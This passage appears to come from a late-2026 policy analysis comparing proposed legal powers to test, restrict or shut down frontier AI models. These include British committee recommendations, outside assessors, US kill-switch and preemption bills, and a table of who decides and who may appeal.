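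The nuclear industry's experience partly supports that defence. After the Three Mile Island accident, American plant operators founded an institute that inspects and grades each plant, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. However, operators know that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. An AI body with no such regulator behind it would have trouble disciplining its largest members.

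### New powers for the British government

On 18 November a cross-party committee of British MPs published a longer list of missing powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. It identifies ten gaps in British law. Britain has, for example, no definition of acceptable risk, no statutory right for its testers to see a model, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. The MPs also want stronger safeguards before a developer does something irreversible, such as releasing a model's weights.

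With those powers, a British minister could have UK AISI check the rival's claim, restrict the model in Britain if necessary and then answer to Parliament. The minister could not have kept Fable 5 running in June, when an American order cut off both users and testers in Britain. The committee accepts that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and therefore beyond British jurisdiction. A developer that disliked Britain's conditions could choose not to sell there. Partly for this reason, the committee is also seeking evidence on a global convention, which Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

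The government has not committed to any of this. Eight weeks before the committee's report, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to its chair, Liam Byrne, that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Another parliamentary report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), had just warned that no single body coordinates AI regulation in Britain. The government normally has two months to reply to a committee, so its reply to Byrne's committee is due around 18 January 2027.

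### Outside assessors for the voluntary review

A more modest American proposal would keep Executive Order 14409 and add independent checks. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and security agencies would still make the final decisions. Liu concedes that this would take more time and money, but considers the increase manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts.

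These centres depend on the Pentagon for money rather than on developers, which would have been awkward in June, when the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court. The larger weakness is that the review would remain voluntary. A developer could refuse to hand over its model or its logs, and Lutnick could still send his letter. One advantage is that the president could make the change without waiting for Congress.

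### The bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to the emergency power that Rasser wants. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down those systems. The secretary of homeland security could order either step after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

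Yet the bill would probably not have applied to Fable 5. It covers a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Fable 5 was three days old and had earned almost nothing, so it could meet the revenue threshold only if the department treated it as a new version of an older system. The bill also covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Amazon's researchers were red-teaming. It may not cover the July attack on Hugging Face either, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, because that attack began inside a test of an unreleased model.

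Sponsors could amend those definitions fairly easily. Deciding what should trigger an order is harder. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article on a risk-management website, warns that federal and Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns leave the trigger undefined. Under a power to stop "catastrophic harm," officials and the developer would have no test for settling a dispute over how severe a bypass is.

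The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. It grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state rules for three years and that a safety group criticised as too weak, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but she has not yet published its bill text.

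In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters story cited by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes principles from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

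None of these bills is close to becoming law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected to their leadership, wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, when unfinished bills lapse. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but before the midterms Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

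### What should happen to state laws

In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress, not the states, must act because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, also want a federal law, but they asked Congress in a September letter to Senate leaders to set a minimum that states could exceed. They also wanted government, not AI companies, to write binding safety standards.

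The test case suggests treating shutdowns and disclosure differently. If California, New York and the federal government could each order an emergency shutdown, a developer might receive conflicting orders about the same bypass in one weekend. The states would also lack the classified intelligence. But a developer can send much the same safety report to several states, and the three state laws on frontier models already have similar requirements. Overriding these laws would remove some of the little evidence the public now gets, since the White House has not even published its framework for reviewing models.

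### Who would decide, and where a developer could appeal

| Design | Who decides what happens to the model | First step open to them | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser's agency | The agency | Test the rival's claim | Federal court, unless Congress rules it out |
| Hazard levels and examiners | Nobody named | Examiners test the safeguards on site | None provided |
| Microsoft's plan | Government, under new legislation | Ask for information and more tests | Depends on the legislation |
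| Industry body modelled on FINRA | The body, with a government supervisor | Its own technical review | The supervisor, then federal court |
| British committee's powers | The British government | Have UK AISI check the claim | Judicial review in the High Court |
| Outside assessors (Federation of American Scientists) | Security agencies, if the developer takes part | Ask a research centre to assess the model | None in the executive order |
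| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | Order a slowdown or shutdown, if the bill applies | Federal court, unless Congress rules it out |

The American entries for federal court assume that a developer could challenge the order as arbitrary, which it cannot do with an export order. A new law would therefore help only if it also stopped officials from using an export letter for the same purpose, since an official in a hurry could otherwise choose the power with the fewest checks.

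Even a right to sue may work too slowly for a dispute as short as June's. To help in such a case, a law would need to require the government to justify an emergency order within days. It would also need to settle whether customers could appeal, as Legion LegalTech tried to do, and whether a hospital could complain that officials had left a dangerous model on sale.

### The case for no new federal mandate

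Some critics would prefer none of these designs, as Kessler's doubts about regulation and Londono's hopes for an industry standard suggest. The June dispute partly supports their view, because the documented losses came from the government's order, which cut off customers and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. If the problem was that an official had too much discretion, giving another official the power to shut models down would be an odd way to fix it.

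Congress could instead restrict the power that Lutnick used. It could forbid private export letters about remote use of a model, or make each letter expire after 14 days unless the department published its reasons. Developers would have no new duties. They would still face state law, consumer protection law and lawsuits from people they harmed, and would lose customers if their models proved dangerous. Legislators could also wait until testing methods had improved.

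The evidence on safeguards supports this position less. FAR.AI's cheap attacks on two leading models show that market pressure had not led every developer to protect its model well. Anthropic's new filter and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 both came after officials had shown that they could act against a developer.

If Congress removed the export power without replacing it, officials facing a dangerous bypass could only ask the developer to fix it. That would be enough if developers nearly always agreed. The June case is poor evidence of whether they would, because the claim that Anthropic refused such a request rests on Sacks's account.
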